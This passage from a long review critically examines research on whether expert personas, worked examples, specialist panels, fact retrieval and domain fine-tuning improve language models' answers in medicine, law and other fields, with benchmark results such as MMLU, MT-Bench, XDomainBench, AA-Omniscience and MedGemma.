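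The scoring method makes that more likely. For each MMLU question, the team calculated which of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated as the most probable next token, instead of having it write an answer. This is a standard way to measure stored knowledge, but users read written answers, and a persona can affect those differently from letter probabilities.

Written answers also got worse in some cases. Mistral-7B correctly gave 35/36 when asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. When a detailed prompt cast it as a rigorous mathematician, it answered that nine outcomes total less than 3, although only a pair of ones does. The question came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations in eight categories that a model scores from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from text and 0.60 for science, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding,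 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. Each category has only ten conversations, so the smaller changes are weak evidence of an effect.

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by the stage of training in which a model learns each ability. A model learns facts during its first, general training, and learns tone, format and how to follow instructions later. A persona is an instruction, so it strengthens what the model learned in the later stage and may interfere with recall of facts. This explanation fits the better formatting and weaker coding, but it fits less well with the reasoning scores, which rose by 0.40 although the paper lists reasoning among the abilities that personas damage.

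Their remedy, a system called PRISM, applies persona-like behaviour only to questions where it is likely to help. The model answers practice questions with and without a persona and judges which answer is better. The team then trains a small addition to the weights to imitate the persona answers it judged better, and a switch that turns the addition off for other questions. With PRISM, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 71.7% on MMLU, and its average on MT-Bench rose from 7.56 to 7.76. A user can get part of this benefit by leaving the persona out of factual questions and using it only to set the tone of a letter or a summary.

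### Expert roles in written advice

People who consult a professional seldom want a multiple-choice answer. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested expert roles on 1,140 open questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. In one, a person asks whether to worry about chest pain that has lasted three days and gets worse on the stairs. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered each question under four conditions: with no role, with a general expert role, with one of 38 detailed roles that a search had matched to the question, and with a detailed role that a second model had picked from the search results. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without knowing which prompt had produced them.

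| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.390 |
| General expert role | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.373 |
| Detailed role, picked by search | 3.986 | 3.896 | 4.514 | 4.349 |
| Detailed role, picked by search and a second model | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.382 |

The averages in the last column barely differ because every kind of role made the answers seem more expert but less clear, and these two changes nearly cancel out. The general role did not change accuracy, and the detailed roles lowered it slightly.

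In medicine, the best detailed role averaged 4.457 against 4.394 for the plain prompt, but in law the plain prompt scored highest, at 4.254. Xiao and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the type of question. On requests for advice, the best role scored 4.403 and the plain prompt 4.376. On requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, the plain prompt led by 4.435 to 4.319. Someone with chest pain benefits from warnings and a clear next step, while someone who wants a concept explained has to look for the explanation among the caveats. The legal questions leaned towards explanation. A role might therefore help more when a client asks what to do next, but the paper gives no separate scores for legal advice.

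The gain in medicine was 0.063 on a five-point scale, as scored by a model acting as judge. The two kinds of detailed role produced much longer answers, with more technical terms and more caveats. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may favour such features for their own sake, and a small model could easily score professional vocabulary as expertise. They describe no answer key from doctors or lawyers, so even the accuracy scores are one model's ratings of another's answers. This limits what the study can show about errors, because if both models have learned the same outdated rule, the judge will mark the wrong answer as accurate.

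### How far the persona studies agree

The three studies give little reason to expect an expert role to turn a wrong answer into a right one. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found small gains from tailored personas and no clear gain from the simple kind that most people type. Xiao and colleagues found no gain in accuracy. Hu and colleagues found losses, and the main disagreement is over whether those losses would appear in ordinary use. Luz de Araujo's team took answers from text the models wrote, while Hu's team compared the probabilities of four letters. The teams also used different personas and largely different models. Scoring the same models and personas both ways would show which of these differences matters.

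The studies by Hu and Xiao also both found that roles can improve the form of an answer, though both used a language model to score the answers. A persona is therefore a legitimate way for a solicitor to get a formal letter, or for a doctor to get a cautious note to a patient. But the reader may take the professional tone as evidence that the content is correct.

None of these experiments included the leading models of December 2026, and it is unclear how the findings apply to larger systems. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models gained more from tailored expert personas than smaller ones but were just as sensitive to irrelevant names and colours. Hu and colleagues found that models more heavily trained to follow system instructions lost more accuracy on MMLU. Today's leading models are much larger than any in these studies, and their developers also train them heavily to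 follow instructions, so the gains and losses could offset each other.

Most leading models now also reason at length before they answer. The closest equivalents in these experiments are the two R1-Distill models, which were trained to reason this way using output from DeepSeek-R1. On MT-Bench, every persona raised their average scores for reasoning, coding and science, even when it was unrelated to the question. Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra text led the models to reason for longer, and that the expertise in it mattered little. On MMLU, where they could not reason before answering, personas made the same two models less accurate.

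### Adding facts and worked examples

A prompt can also supply something the model lacks. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Chemistry Knowledge in Large Language Models via Prompt Engineering*, tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general-purpose model from 2023. They wrote 1,280 questions about 40 small molecules, 40 enzymes and 40 crystals, covering properties such as melting point, active site and density. They compared five kinds of prompt: the bare question, the question with solved examples, an expert role, an instruction to think step by step, and their own method, which shows the model how a chemist would work out the answer.

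To predict whether a small molecule could serve as a drug, chemists often start with Lipinski's Rule of Five, a rule of thumb based on properties such as molecular weight. An expert role only tells the model to behave like someone who knows the rule. A prompt can instead include a worked example that applies the rule, along with the properties needed for the calculation.

The chemistry method beat the other four on nearly all the tasks about molecules and crystals, and on more than half of those about enzymes. It helped most where the model had to reason in words from knowledge of the field, and least where it had to recall a measured value such as a melting point, which a worked example cannot supply if the model never learned it. Even with this method, accuracy was generally below 30% for molecules heavier than 300 grams per mole and below 15% for crystals with more than ten atoms in their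 formula.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often the model was wrong when it did answer. They divided its accuracy by the share of questions it attempted and subtracted the result from 1. For example, a model that attempts 80% of the questions and scores 60% overall is wrong on 25% of those it attempts (1 − 0.6/0.8). Questions that came with several additional properties had the lowest error rates under every kind of prompt, which is some evidence that relevant facts reduce false statements. The chemistry method lowered the error rate for three of four types of question but raised it for numerical answers that the model had to deduce, such as a molecular weight. The method made the model attempt more of these, but many of the extra answers were wrong.

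Their method combines several changes. The model answers as several experts, each with worked examples and chemical knowledge, and the most common answer is chosen. The expert role alone did worse on most tasks, so role-play does not explain the result, but the voting may account for part of it. A model also graded the answers in words, apparently the same one that had written them. The study therefore supports the combination as a whole, for a model that is now very old.

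Medprompt, which Microsoft researchers published in November 2023, applied a similar idea to medicine. For each question, the software found similar practice questions and added them to the prompt with reasoning that GPT-4 had written. It then asked GPT-4 several times with the answer options in a different order and took the most common choice. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that GPT-4 reached 90.2% this way on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Models with further medical training scored lower at the time.

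A year later, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) found in *From Medprompt to o1* that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, beat GPT-4 with Medprompt even when o1-preview was given only the plain question. Adding worked examples lowered o1-preview's scores. Reasoning models could now do much of what the elaborate prompt had done. But reasoning cannot supply facts that a model has never seen, such as a current statute or a patient's test results.

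Specialist vocabulary, such as "sepsis" instead of "infection" or "embezzlement" instead of "crime", is a weaker kind of addition. *Prompt Engineering* (Schreiter, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Göttingen, tested the effect of word specificity on four models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral Large 2. Software replaced the nouns, verbs or adjectives in questions on science, medicine and law with more general or more specific related words, changing a third, two thirds or all of the replaceable words. More specific nouns made almost no difference overall, while more specific verbs significantly lowered performance on reasoning tasks.

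The replacement words came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and a more specific word often means something else. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to an infection, so replacing "infection" with "sepsis" changes the patient's condition. Some of the harm may therefore come from questions that no longer quite made sense. Schreiter's results are a reason not to add technical language to a prompt for its own sake, but they do not show that precision is useless. A user who knows that the diagnosis is sepsis should say so, because that is a fact about the case.

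### One legal question written four ways

Suppose that in June 2026 the English tenant described earlier asks a model with no web access and training data that ended in 2025: "I signed a twelve-month assured shorthold tenancy in January 2026. Can I leave before it ends, and how much notice must I give?" Under the new rules, she can leave on two months' notice. No study included this question, so the predictions below are extrapolations from the experiments.

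| Version | What the prompt adds | Likely effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | Clear, but probably based on the old law |
| Persona | "You are an experienced housing solicitor" | The same old law in more professional language |
| Relevant law | The current official text on fixed terms and notice | Probably correct |
| Unrelated field | A clinical description of multiple sclerosis | No better than the plain version, and possibly worse |

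With the plain version, the answer will probably be that she is bound until January 2027 unless her agreement lets her end it sooner. That was sound advice for most tenants when the model's training ended. The law has since changed, and the model has no access to information about the change.

The persona version has the same gap. Going by Xiao and colleagues' results, the answer would be longer, with more legal terms and caveats. One caveat might be to check for recent changes in the law, which would help her if she acted on it. Otherwise the persona could leave her worse off, since a wrong answer is easier to believe when it reads like a solicitor's letter.

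Pasting the current law into the prompt gives the model the fact it lacks. The official text answers the tenant's question almost word for word. Statutory text did not help GPT-4 predict prison terms on LawBench, but a prison term depends on how a judge weighs the facts, and the statute gives only a range. The main danger is pasting the wrong text, such as a guide from 2025, which would confirm the model's mistake.

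The clinical description contains nothing about notice. Liang's results suggest that a strong model would mostly ignore it, with at worst a small loss in performance. Irrelevant material that looks relevant is more dangerous, as Chen and colleagues found with criminal charges. A page on Scottish tenancies, which have a different notice period, could therefore mislead the model more than a page on neurology. The clinical description is useful only if the tenant's question depends on her illness, such as whether Universal Credit will cover a bedroom for her carer.

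## Questions that need several fields, and panels of simulated specialists

Whether Universal Credit will pay for the tenant's extra bedroom depends on both benefits rules and medical evidence, and a good answer has to connect them. Few tests combine law with medicine, and most of the evidence on mixed questions comes from other fields. In *XDomainBench*, models scored lower when a conversation combined fields, and most of the drop in their success rate came when a second field was added. To handle such questions, some developers have one model play a panel of specialists, but there is little evidence that this helps. There is somewhat better evidence for giving the model relevant facts from each field.

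### How XDomainBench combines fields

*XDomainBench* contains 8,598 sessions, each a conversation of about six linked questions. They cover 20 fields, including medicine, law, physics and music, and each session draws on one to four of them. The team chose 42 combinations, mostly by measuring how similar the fields' existing questions were and grouping similar fields, such as biology and medicine. Law appears only in single-field sessions.

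To build a mixed session, the team took one question from each field and had a language model combine them into a new opening question. The model then wrote follow-up questions on the same topic. Three models rated each question's difficulty and how much it relied on each field, and the software rejected questions that missed their targets. Models also wrote the reference answers, and the team deleted questions whose answers differed widely. Six doctoral students inspected half of the material and found problems in 0.4% of it. This check makes obvious faults less likely, but the models could all have made the same error in a reference answer, and the students could have missed it too.

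The models under test answer from memory, without a search tool. The main score is recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. A session succeeds if recall averages at least 50% across its questions. If the reference answer is "renal failure", the reply "kidney failure" scores 50%, although it means the same thing. A long paragraph containing both "renal" and "failure" scores 100%, even if it is wrong.

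The paper also reports F1, which penalises extra words. It combines recall, *R*, with precision, *P*, the share of the words in the model's answer that appear in the reference:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

If the long paragraph has 20 words, its precision is 10% and its F1 is 18%.

### Most of the loss comes with the second field

The paper groups six models as "large", including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from 2025. The table gives their average results on problems with definite answers, along with the session success of two individual models.

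| Measure | 1 field | 2 fields | 3 fields | 4 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session success, six large models | 38.7% | 28.1% | 26.7% | 27.1% |
| Recall, six large models | 28.8% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 18.2% |
| F1, six large models | 19.8% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 5.6% |
| Session success, GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 28.8% | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| Session success, Mixtral-8x7B | 74.6% | 46.4% | 48.5% | 49.4% |

Session success falls by 10.6 points when a second field is added and by 1.4 with a third, then rises slightly with a fourth. F1 also falls most when the second field is added. Recall falls by 3.0, 3.3 and then 4.3 points, and is the only measure that fits the paper's claim that the decline accelerates as fields are added.

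These averages compare different sets of fields, but the team also compared the models' recall on the opening question of each mixed session with their recall on the single-field questions it was based on. Across all the models, average recall fell from 19.6% to 16.3% when the question combined two fields, from 19.2% to 13.3% with three, and from 19.9% to 14.7% with four, so the fourth field again added no further loss.

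Recall rose from 34.1% to 48.6% when questions combined biology and medicine, perhaps because the two fields share so much vocabulary and knowledge. When the questions also involved chemistry and physics, recall fell from 30.3% to 15.6%. The new questions were also harder by the paper's own ratings, which may explain part of the average loss. A model could have all the knowledge a mixed question requires and still lose marks because the reference answer is longer or more complicated.

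Researchers could test the tenant's problem the same way, by asking a model about each part separately and then asking it the whole question.

### Why an old model beat GPT-5.2

Mixtral-8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, beat the much newer GPT-5.2 however many fields a session covered. The paper credits mixture of experts, a design ChatLaw also uses, and suggests that this design suits questions that combine fields. But Mixtral already led by 32 points in single-field sessions, which did not require combining fields. The only other model in the paper's mixture-of-experts group, Qwen3-Next-80B, had the largest drop of any model tested, from 89.6% with one field to 34.5% with four.

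Mixtral's recall may have been higher simply because it wrote longer answers. With one field, its recall was 56.4% against GPT-5.2's 30.8%, but their F1 scores were almost equal, at 22.4% and 22.0%. This would happen if Mixtral's answers included more of the expected words along with many others. Models were told to give only the final answer, so GPT-5.2 may have lost marks by following instructions. Length may not fully explain Mixtral's results, since it also led on F1 in mixed sessions, and length cannot explain Qwen3-Next's single-field result, which came with an F1 of 65.7%.

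The multiple-choice results suggest a more basic fault. Guessing among four options would score 25%, but the models' recall averaged 15.2% on questions that combined four fields. Under the paper's rules, a correct letter earns full marks for both recall and F1, and a wrong letter earns nothing, so the average F1 should also be 15.2%, but the paper gives 11.4%. It also reports two very different sets of session success rates averaged across models. One falls from 40.2% with one field to 29.3% with four, and the other from 14.3% to 7.2%.

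The decline is more credible than any of these levels because it also appeared when a panel of model judges marked the answers by meaning instead of by matching words. The share marked correct fell from 37.1% with one field to 33.0%, 29.0% and 26.8% as more fields were added. This decline does not accelerate either. The paper gives no judge scores for individual models, so it remains unclear whether Mixtral gave better answers than GPT-5.2, and the benchmark is not a sound basis for a buyer to choose between them.

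### How errors spread through a conversation

The paper links failed sessions to three patterns. In error accumulation, performance drops at some point and stays low. In a reasoning break, performance drops suddenly because the model loses track of the reasoning. In domain confusion, the model relies on the wrong mix of fields for the question, as it would by treating the tenant's bedroom claim as a purely medical matter.

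In one example, the model handles the early questions in a session, fails on one that is suddenly much harder, and then does worse on later questions too. Because each prompt includes the earlier conversation, the model can base its next answer on a wrong one. A user could limit this by checking each answer and starting a new conversation after a serious mistake.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational, and the team acknowledges that its analysis is not a full causal study. A direct test would be to replace the wrong answer in the transcript with the correct one and check whether the later answers improve.

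### Reliability differs by field

An answer that combines fields also depends on how well the model knows each of them. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 short factual questions in six areas, including law and health, without giving them a search tool. For one question, a model had to name the case on remoteness of damage in contract law that the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries, decided in 2020. The test measures memory for specialised facts, so a model could do well on it and still apply the law badly.

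The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, and the scoring reflects this:

Score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers score zero. This matches the scheme Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a confidence threshold of 0.5. A model that declined every question would have placed fourth among the 36 models, with a score of 0.

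The November 2025 results show the effect. GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly, and Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36%. But GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not get right, or about 49% of all the questions, for a score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, which implies that it was wrong on about 31%. Jackson and colleagues call the 81% a "hallucination rate", but only about 56% of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong.

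No model led in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest in law, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored highest in health. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but only sixteenth overall. The comparison by field shows only where each model fell between the best and worst in that field. A law firm can therefore use it to see which model did best in law, but not whether that model was more reliable on law than on health.

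Newer models do much better. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. For this version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on it than on the old version, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 probably understates the progress.

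The leaders reach similar scores in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. The published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and mostly abstained on the rest. A lawyer who will look up the questions a model leaves unanswered may prefer Gemini. These are overall results, and the overall leader may not be the best in law or in health. Artificial Analysis still compares models within each of those fields only on a relative scale.

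### One model playing several specialists

In a panel, software calls a model several times and gives each call a different role. The members of a panel usually consider the same question from different fields, whereas ChatLaw's agents divide a job into stages. MedAgents (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) was an early medical example. The model names the specialties a question needs, then analyses the question as a specialist in each. Another call merges the analyses into a report. The simulated specialists comment on the report, and the model revises it until they all accept it. A final call then chooses the answer. MDAgents (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) added a first step that judges how difficult a question is and sends easy questions to one simulated doctor and harder ones to a team.

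*MirrorMind* (2025) describes a panel that imitates individual scientists. The system identifies the fields a question involves, picks keywords for each, and uses a map of scientific concepts to find up to 24 researchers who have published on them. GPT-4o mini then plays each researcher, reading that person's most relevant papers and writing a plan for answering the question. The system merges the plans, removes duplicates, and places the result above the question for a different model, Tongyi DeepResearch, which answers it.

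The team tested this on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Software selected questions that touched at least two of six fields: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, computing and economics. Tongyi DeepResearch got 6% right without the plan and 12% with it. The reported 100% relative gain is a rise from three correct answers to six. Even if the plan corrected three wrong answers and spoiled none, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four.

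One of the paper's examples shows how a plan might help. The question described experiments meant to suppress genes in young and old brain stem cells. Without the plan, the model drew conclusions from experiments in which the suppression had failed. With the plan, it excluded those experiments first and reached the right answer. Checking that an experiment worked before interpreting it is a useful research habit, but one well-written instruction might have produced it without a panel.

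The comparison also favoured the panel, because Tongyi DeepResearch on its own received neither the researchers' papers nor the output of the extra calls to GPT-4o mini. The *MirrorMind* experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the roles from that of the added text and computation. A fairer test would give one model the same papers and as much computation, for example by having it answer repeatedly and taking the most common result. Medprompt raised GPT-4's medical scores partly through such voting, without any panel. If the panel still did better in this fairer test, the roles would explain some of the difference.

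### Whether a panel corrects errors or repeats them

A panel can correct a mistake only if some of its members do not share it. Suppose three members vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

If three simulated specialists make errors independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. If each is right only 30% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 22%. If all three always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't change accuracy.

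Roles played by one model are far from independent, because every role uses the same weights. If the model's training ended before English law abolished fixed terms, a simulated solicitor, benefits adviser and judge may all tell the tenant that she must stay until January 2027. A reader could mistake this repeated error for confirmation. Discussion among the roles could make this worse if one that had the right answer switches to the others' wrong one.

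A panel is more likely to catch errors if its members use different models or documents, or if one member checks the others. Chen and colleagues' results on Chinese criminal charges modestly support using a separate checker. *MirrorMind* also describes a fact checker and a consistency checker, but the three-stage workflow in its 50-question test included neither, so that test cannot show whether such checkers work.

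### Supplying facts from several fields

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested a simpler approach. They stored 90 facts from pharmacology, materials science and clinical trial design, each as a short record with a subject, a relation, a value and a source. The software identifies the subject and relation in a question, fetches the matching record and gives it to the model. They asked 15 questions that crossed the fields, such as how a compound's binding properties might affect the choice of material for delivering it.

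An AI model scored the answers from 1 to 5. With the stored facts, the average score for groundedness (how far the claims could be traced to the source data) rose from 2.2 to 4.8. Specificity rose from 3.40 to 4.87, and practical usefulness from 3.40 to 4.13.

Much of the gain in groundedness comes from the test's design, because the comparison model received no facts to draw on. The test shows that a model can use facts from several fields when it has them, but not that its conclusions were correct or that this way of storing facts works better than pasting all 90 into the prompt.

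Another of their experiments comes closer to that comparison, but it covered only pharmacology. Each of its 19 questions required two facts from a set of 500, for example to identify a drug from its targets and then give its potency. The model answered none correctly without the facts, six with all 500 in the prompt, and 15 when the software fetched the relevant ones, so selecting the facts helped as well as supplying them. The four remaining errors arose when the software failed to identify both steps.

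Whether the software finds the right record also depends on how the user words the question. In a separate check, Zahn and Chana found that it handled clear questions perfectly but missed 20% of unusually phrased ones. A tenant who asks about "a room for the person who helps me at night" might not retrieve a rule filed under "non-resident overnight carer". She would do better to paste in the bedroom rule and her doctor's letter about the care she needs.

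## Does training on one field beat the model it started from?

Further training helps most on tasks and formats that resemble the training material, but it does not reliably make a model better at medicine or law in general. In the fairest comparisons, which cover models from 2023 and 2024, most medical models did no better than the general-purpose models they came from. Some newer specialised models do beat their base models, most clearly on medical images. Further training can also damage a model's existing knowledge, and the knowledge it adds goes out of date.

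### A fair test of medical models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared each of seven medical language models with its base model on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. The two models in each pair had the same size and design, so they differed only in the medical training.

The team chose a prompt for each model separately. For every question set, they tried 11 layouts with ten sets of three worked examples and kept the best-scoring of the 110 combinations on practice questions. To allow for chance, they then redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times and each time measured the medical model's lead over the model it started from. They counted a medical model as better only if the middle 95% of those leads were all above zero.

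The medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Two of the seven models, OpenBioLLM-70B and BioMistral-7B, had 10 of the 11 wins.

Many of the losses arose because the marking program counted an answer as wrong if it could not tell which option the model had chosen. When the team restricted the models to naming an option letter, the losses fell to 14.7% and the ties rose to 74.1%, while the wins stayed at about 11%. Medical training had apparently made some models worse at giving a clear answer and added little knowledge. Jeong and colleagues point out that most of the medical models trained mainly on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and that the training data of general-purpose models often already includes PubMed.

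Examination questions are a poor guide to hospital work, so *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) added three more medical models and eight sets of questions about clinical notes. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models beat the models they started from in 26.7% of comparisons on these questions, tied in 16.7% and lost in 56.7%.

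That last figure, 56.7%, comes from only 30 comparisons, of which the medical models lost 17. Most of the notes were too long to fit into the prompt alongside worked examples, which left three question sets. In two, the model has to say what an abbreviation in a note stands for, and in the third, whether one statement follows from another. Without worked examples, the longer notes could be included too, and the medical models won 28% of comparisons and lost 36%. Neither result shows an advantage from medical training, but the 56.7% is not a general failure rate on clinical notes.

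A hospital might still prefer to start with a medical model when fine-tuning for its own task. The extended study tested this by fine-tuning both models in each pair on the same practice questions. On examination questions, the medical models won 53.8% of the comparisons and lost none, but their average lead was only 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties.

### How a shared prompt can create a gain

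Developers often test a new model and its base model with the same prompt. If they chose that prompt because it suits the new model, the base model is at a disadvantage.

The choice of prompt made a large difference when Clinical-Camel-70B was compared with Meta's Llama-2-70B, the model it was made from. When each model had its own best prompt, Clinical-Camel won on none of 11 sets of examination questions and lost on four. When Jeong and colleagues gave both models the prompt that worked best for Clinical-Camel, it won on six and lost on none. For one question set, the main difference between the layouts that worked best for the two models was whether asterisks or hash signs marked the word "Question".

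Counting differences that could be due to chance as wins inflates the gain further. In the first study, medical models given no worked examples in the prompt won 9.4% of the comparisons under the fair rules. That share rose to 70.5% when both models used the medical model's prompt and any lead counted as a win. The extended study covered nine medical model families, and none of their developers had tested whether their original gains were statistically significant.

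Every question in these studies had a fixed set of possible answers, so the results do not show whether medical training improves advice to a patient or a discharge letter. The models are also old, and developers have since used different data and methods, so the findings may not apply to newer models.

### Legal models that improved

In *SaulLM-7B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B, a small general-purpose model, on 30 billion tokens of English-language legal text. Equall, the legal company where most of the team worked, then did the same on a much larger scale in *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024). The team started from two versions of Mistral's Mixtral and collected about 520 billion tokens, including judgments, statutes, company filings and a lot of legal text from the web.

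To isolate the effect of continued pretraining, the team gave two versions of the smaller Mixtral the same fine-tuning, but first trained only one of them on the legal text. That version scored about 7% higher on a set of mostly American legal reasoning tasks and did better in all five categories. However, the team does not report choosing the best prompt for each version separately. The finished models also beat GPT-4 as it was in May 2024, but were slightly worse than general-purpose models at following ordinary instructions.

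In more recent work, the gains are mainly in small models. *LegalOne* (2026) describes a family of Chinese legal models built from Alibaba's Qwen3. The legal model with 1.7 billion weights clearly beat the general-purpose Qwen3 of the same size and roughly matched the one with 8 billion. In the labour-law test described earlier, Lan and colleagues' own model came first with 0.68 out of 1, while the best earlier legal model scored 0.29.

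A specialised model keeps the weaknesses of its base model, and a newer general-purpose model can outperform both. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports averages of 0.37 and 0.45 for two older Chinese legal models on a test where Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75. The study's newly trained models did beat Gemini on the legal knowledge part of the test, by 0.689 to 0.644. In medicine, by contrast, a general-purpose model, Llama-3-8B, outscored a specialised model with nearly nine times as many weights in a 2024 public ranking.

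Legal training or skill at legal tasks also does not guarantee that a model can judge other models' legal answers well. On *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell better legal answers from worse ones, general-purpose models took most of the top places, led by Claude Opus 4.7 with nearly 87 points. A law firm that uses one model to check another's drafts should therefore test how well the first model does this.

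### MedGemma: large gains on images, small gains on notes

Google's MedGemma offers the most detailed recent comparison. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes medical models made from Gemma 3, a general-purpose model that reads text and images. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an updated version made from the same model. The table compares the small versions, with 4 billion weights, and also includes Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model.

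| Task (score out of 100) | Gemma 3 4B (base) | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA examination questions | 50.7 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 95.1 |
| MedXpertQA, harder questions in text | 11.6 | 14.2 | 16.4 | 78.2 |
| Findings on chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 32.6 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 51.2 |
| Microscope images of tissue | 37.1 | 69.8 | 70.0 | 59.1 |
| Questions about clinical notes | 78.0 | 79.4 | 80.4 | 95.0 |
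| Extracting data from lab reports (Google's dataset 3) | 61 | 50 | 71 | 90 |

The smaller MedGemma model gained almost 14 points on MedQA, partly because Google trained MedGemma on 9,275 questions from MedQA's training set. It gained 2.6 points on MedXpertQA, which the team kept out of training. The 27-billion-parameter model gained 10 points on MedXpertQA, so it learned something that applied to unfamiliar questions.

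MedGemma was barely better than Gemma on clinical notes. At 27 billion parameters, MedGemma scored 90.7% and Gemma scored 90.3%, a difference of about four questions out of 962. This fits what Jeong and colleagues found with older models.

Training on medical images did help. Google trained the first MedGemma on about 32.5 million small patches of microscope images with descriptions, most of which were probably not in any general-purpose model's training data. The resulting small model beat Gemini 3 Pro at classifying tissue. MedGemma 1.5 can also describe whole microscope slides. Its descriptions scored 49.4 for similarity to the pathologists' wording, compared with 2.3 for Gemma and 12.2 for Gemini 3 Pro, though some of that gap comes from learning how the hospital phrases its reports.

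MedGemma also does well in an outside test. On *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026), which asks models to explain medical images to laypeople, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 67.2, above GPT-5.5 (60.6) and Claude Opus 4.7 (64.1) but below Gemini 2.5 Flash (70.6). This is impressive for a model that a hospital can run on its own computers, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the medical training.

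### Training or retrieval?

He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Select to Know*, compared further training with retrieval in medicine, law and finance, using Qwen2.5-7B.

The paper's own method is a form of fine-tuning. A larger model turns passages from textbooks and similar sources into questions. Qwen answers each question twice, with and without the passage, and software combines the two answers a few words at a time. The software generally follows the answer written with the passage, but switches to the other where Qwen is clearly more confident without the passage. Training on these combined answers gives extra weight to words that were hard for Qwen to predict. A last stage of training rewards correct answers to questions that combine several facts.

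| Method | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no additions | 33.5% | 15.9% | 18.0% |
| Simple retrieval | 34.2% | 6.1% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.4% | 15.3% | 23.1% |
| Select to Know | 38.6% | 26.2% | 25.8% |

He and colleagues conclude that putting knowledge into the weights is the more promising approach for questions that need complex reasoning. The results for ordinary fine-tuning give that conclusion little support, since it helped only in finance. The low starting scores also weaken the conclusion. Qwen scored 18% in finance, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, yet it gave the right answer at least once in five attempts on 62% of the questions. The format of its answers probably explains part of the low score, and the new method's final stage explicitly rewarded the correct format.

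Their retrieval was also basic. It used BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. A year later, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same formula with the same Qwen model in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* and got very different results. Their system monitors the model's internal calculations for signs of a factual error, searches only when it finds them, and has the model redo that step. On a set of Indian medical entrance questions, accuracy rose from 57% to almost 82% without any change to Qwen's weights.

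The two studies used different medical questions, but the main difference is probably the material the models could search. Zhao and colleagues used facts written by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a far stronger model, with a separate collection for each set of questions. They removed direct answers, but a working doctor would still have no collection like these. Their result shows what retrieval can do with excellent material, while Select to Know shows that a model can do worse with poorly matched passages than with none.

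### Forgetting and fabrication

The first MedGemma is a clear case of forgetting. The 27-billion-parameter version scored below Gemma on all four tests of extracting data from laboratory reports, and on one set of 56 artificial reports it scored 5 to Gemma's 52. Google then added laboratory reports to the training data for the small MedGemma 1.5, which beat its base model on the three sets that resembled the new data. On a fourth, public set of only 14 images, it led by 2 points.

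Forgetting is a risk to test for, but it is not inevitable. Developers can limit it by mixing general material into the training data. The SaulLM team added about 2% general text, from sources such as Wikipedia, and 5% mathematics to preserve reasoning. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on German law, found almost no loss. Gemma 3 12B scored 71.6% on MMLU before training and 71.0% after, and its score on school science questions rose slightly.

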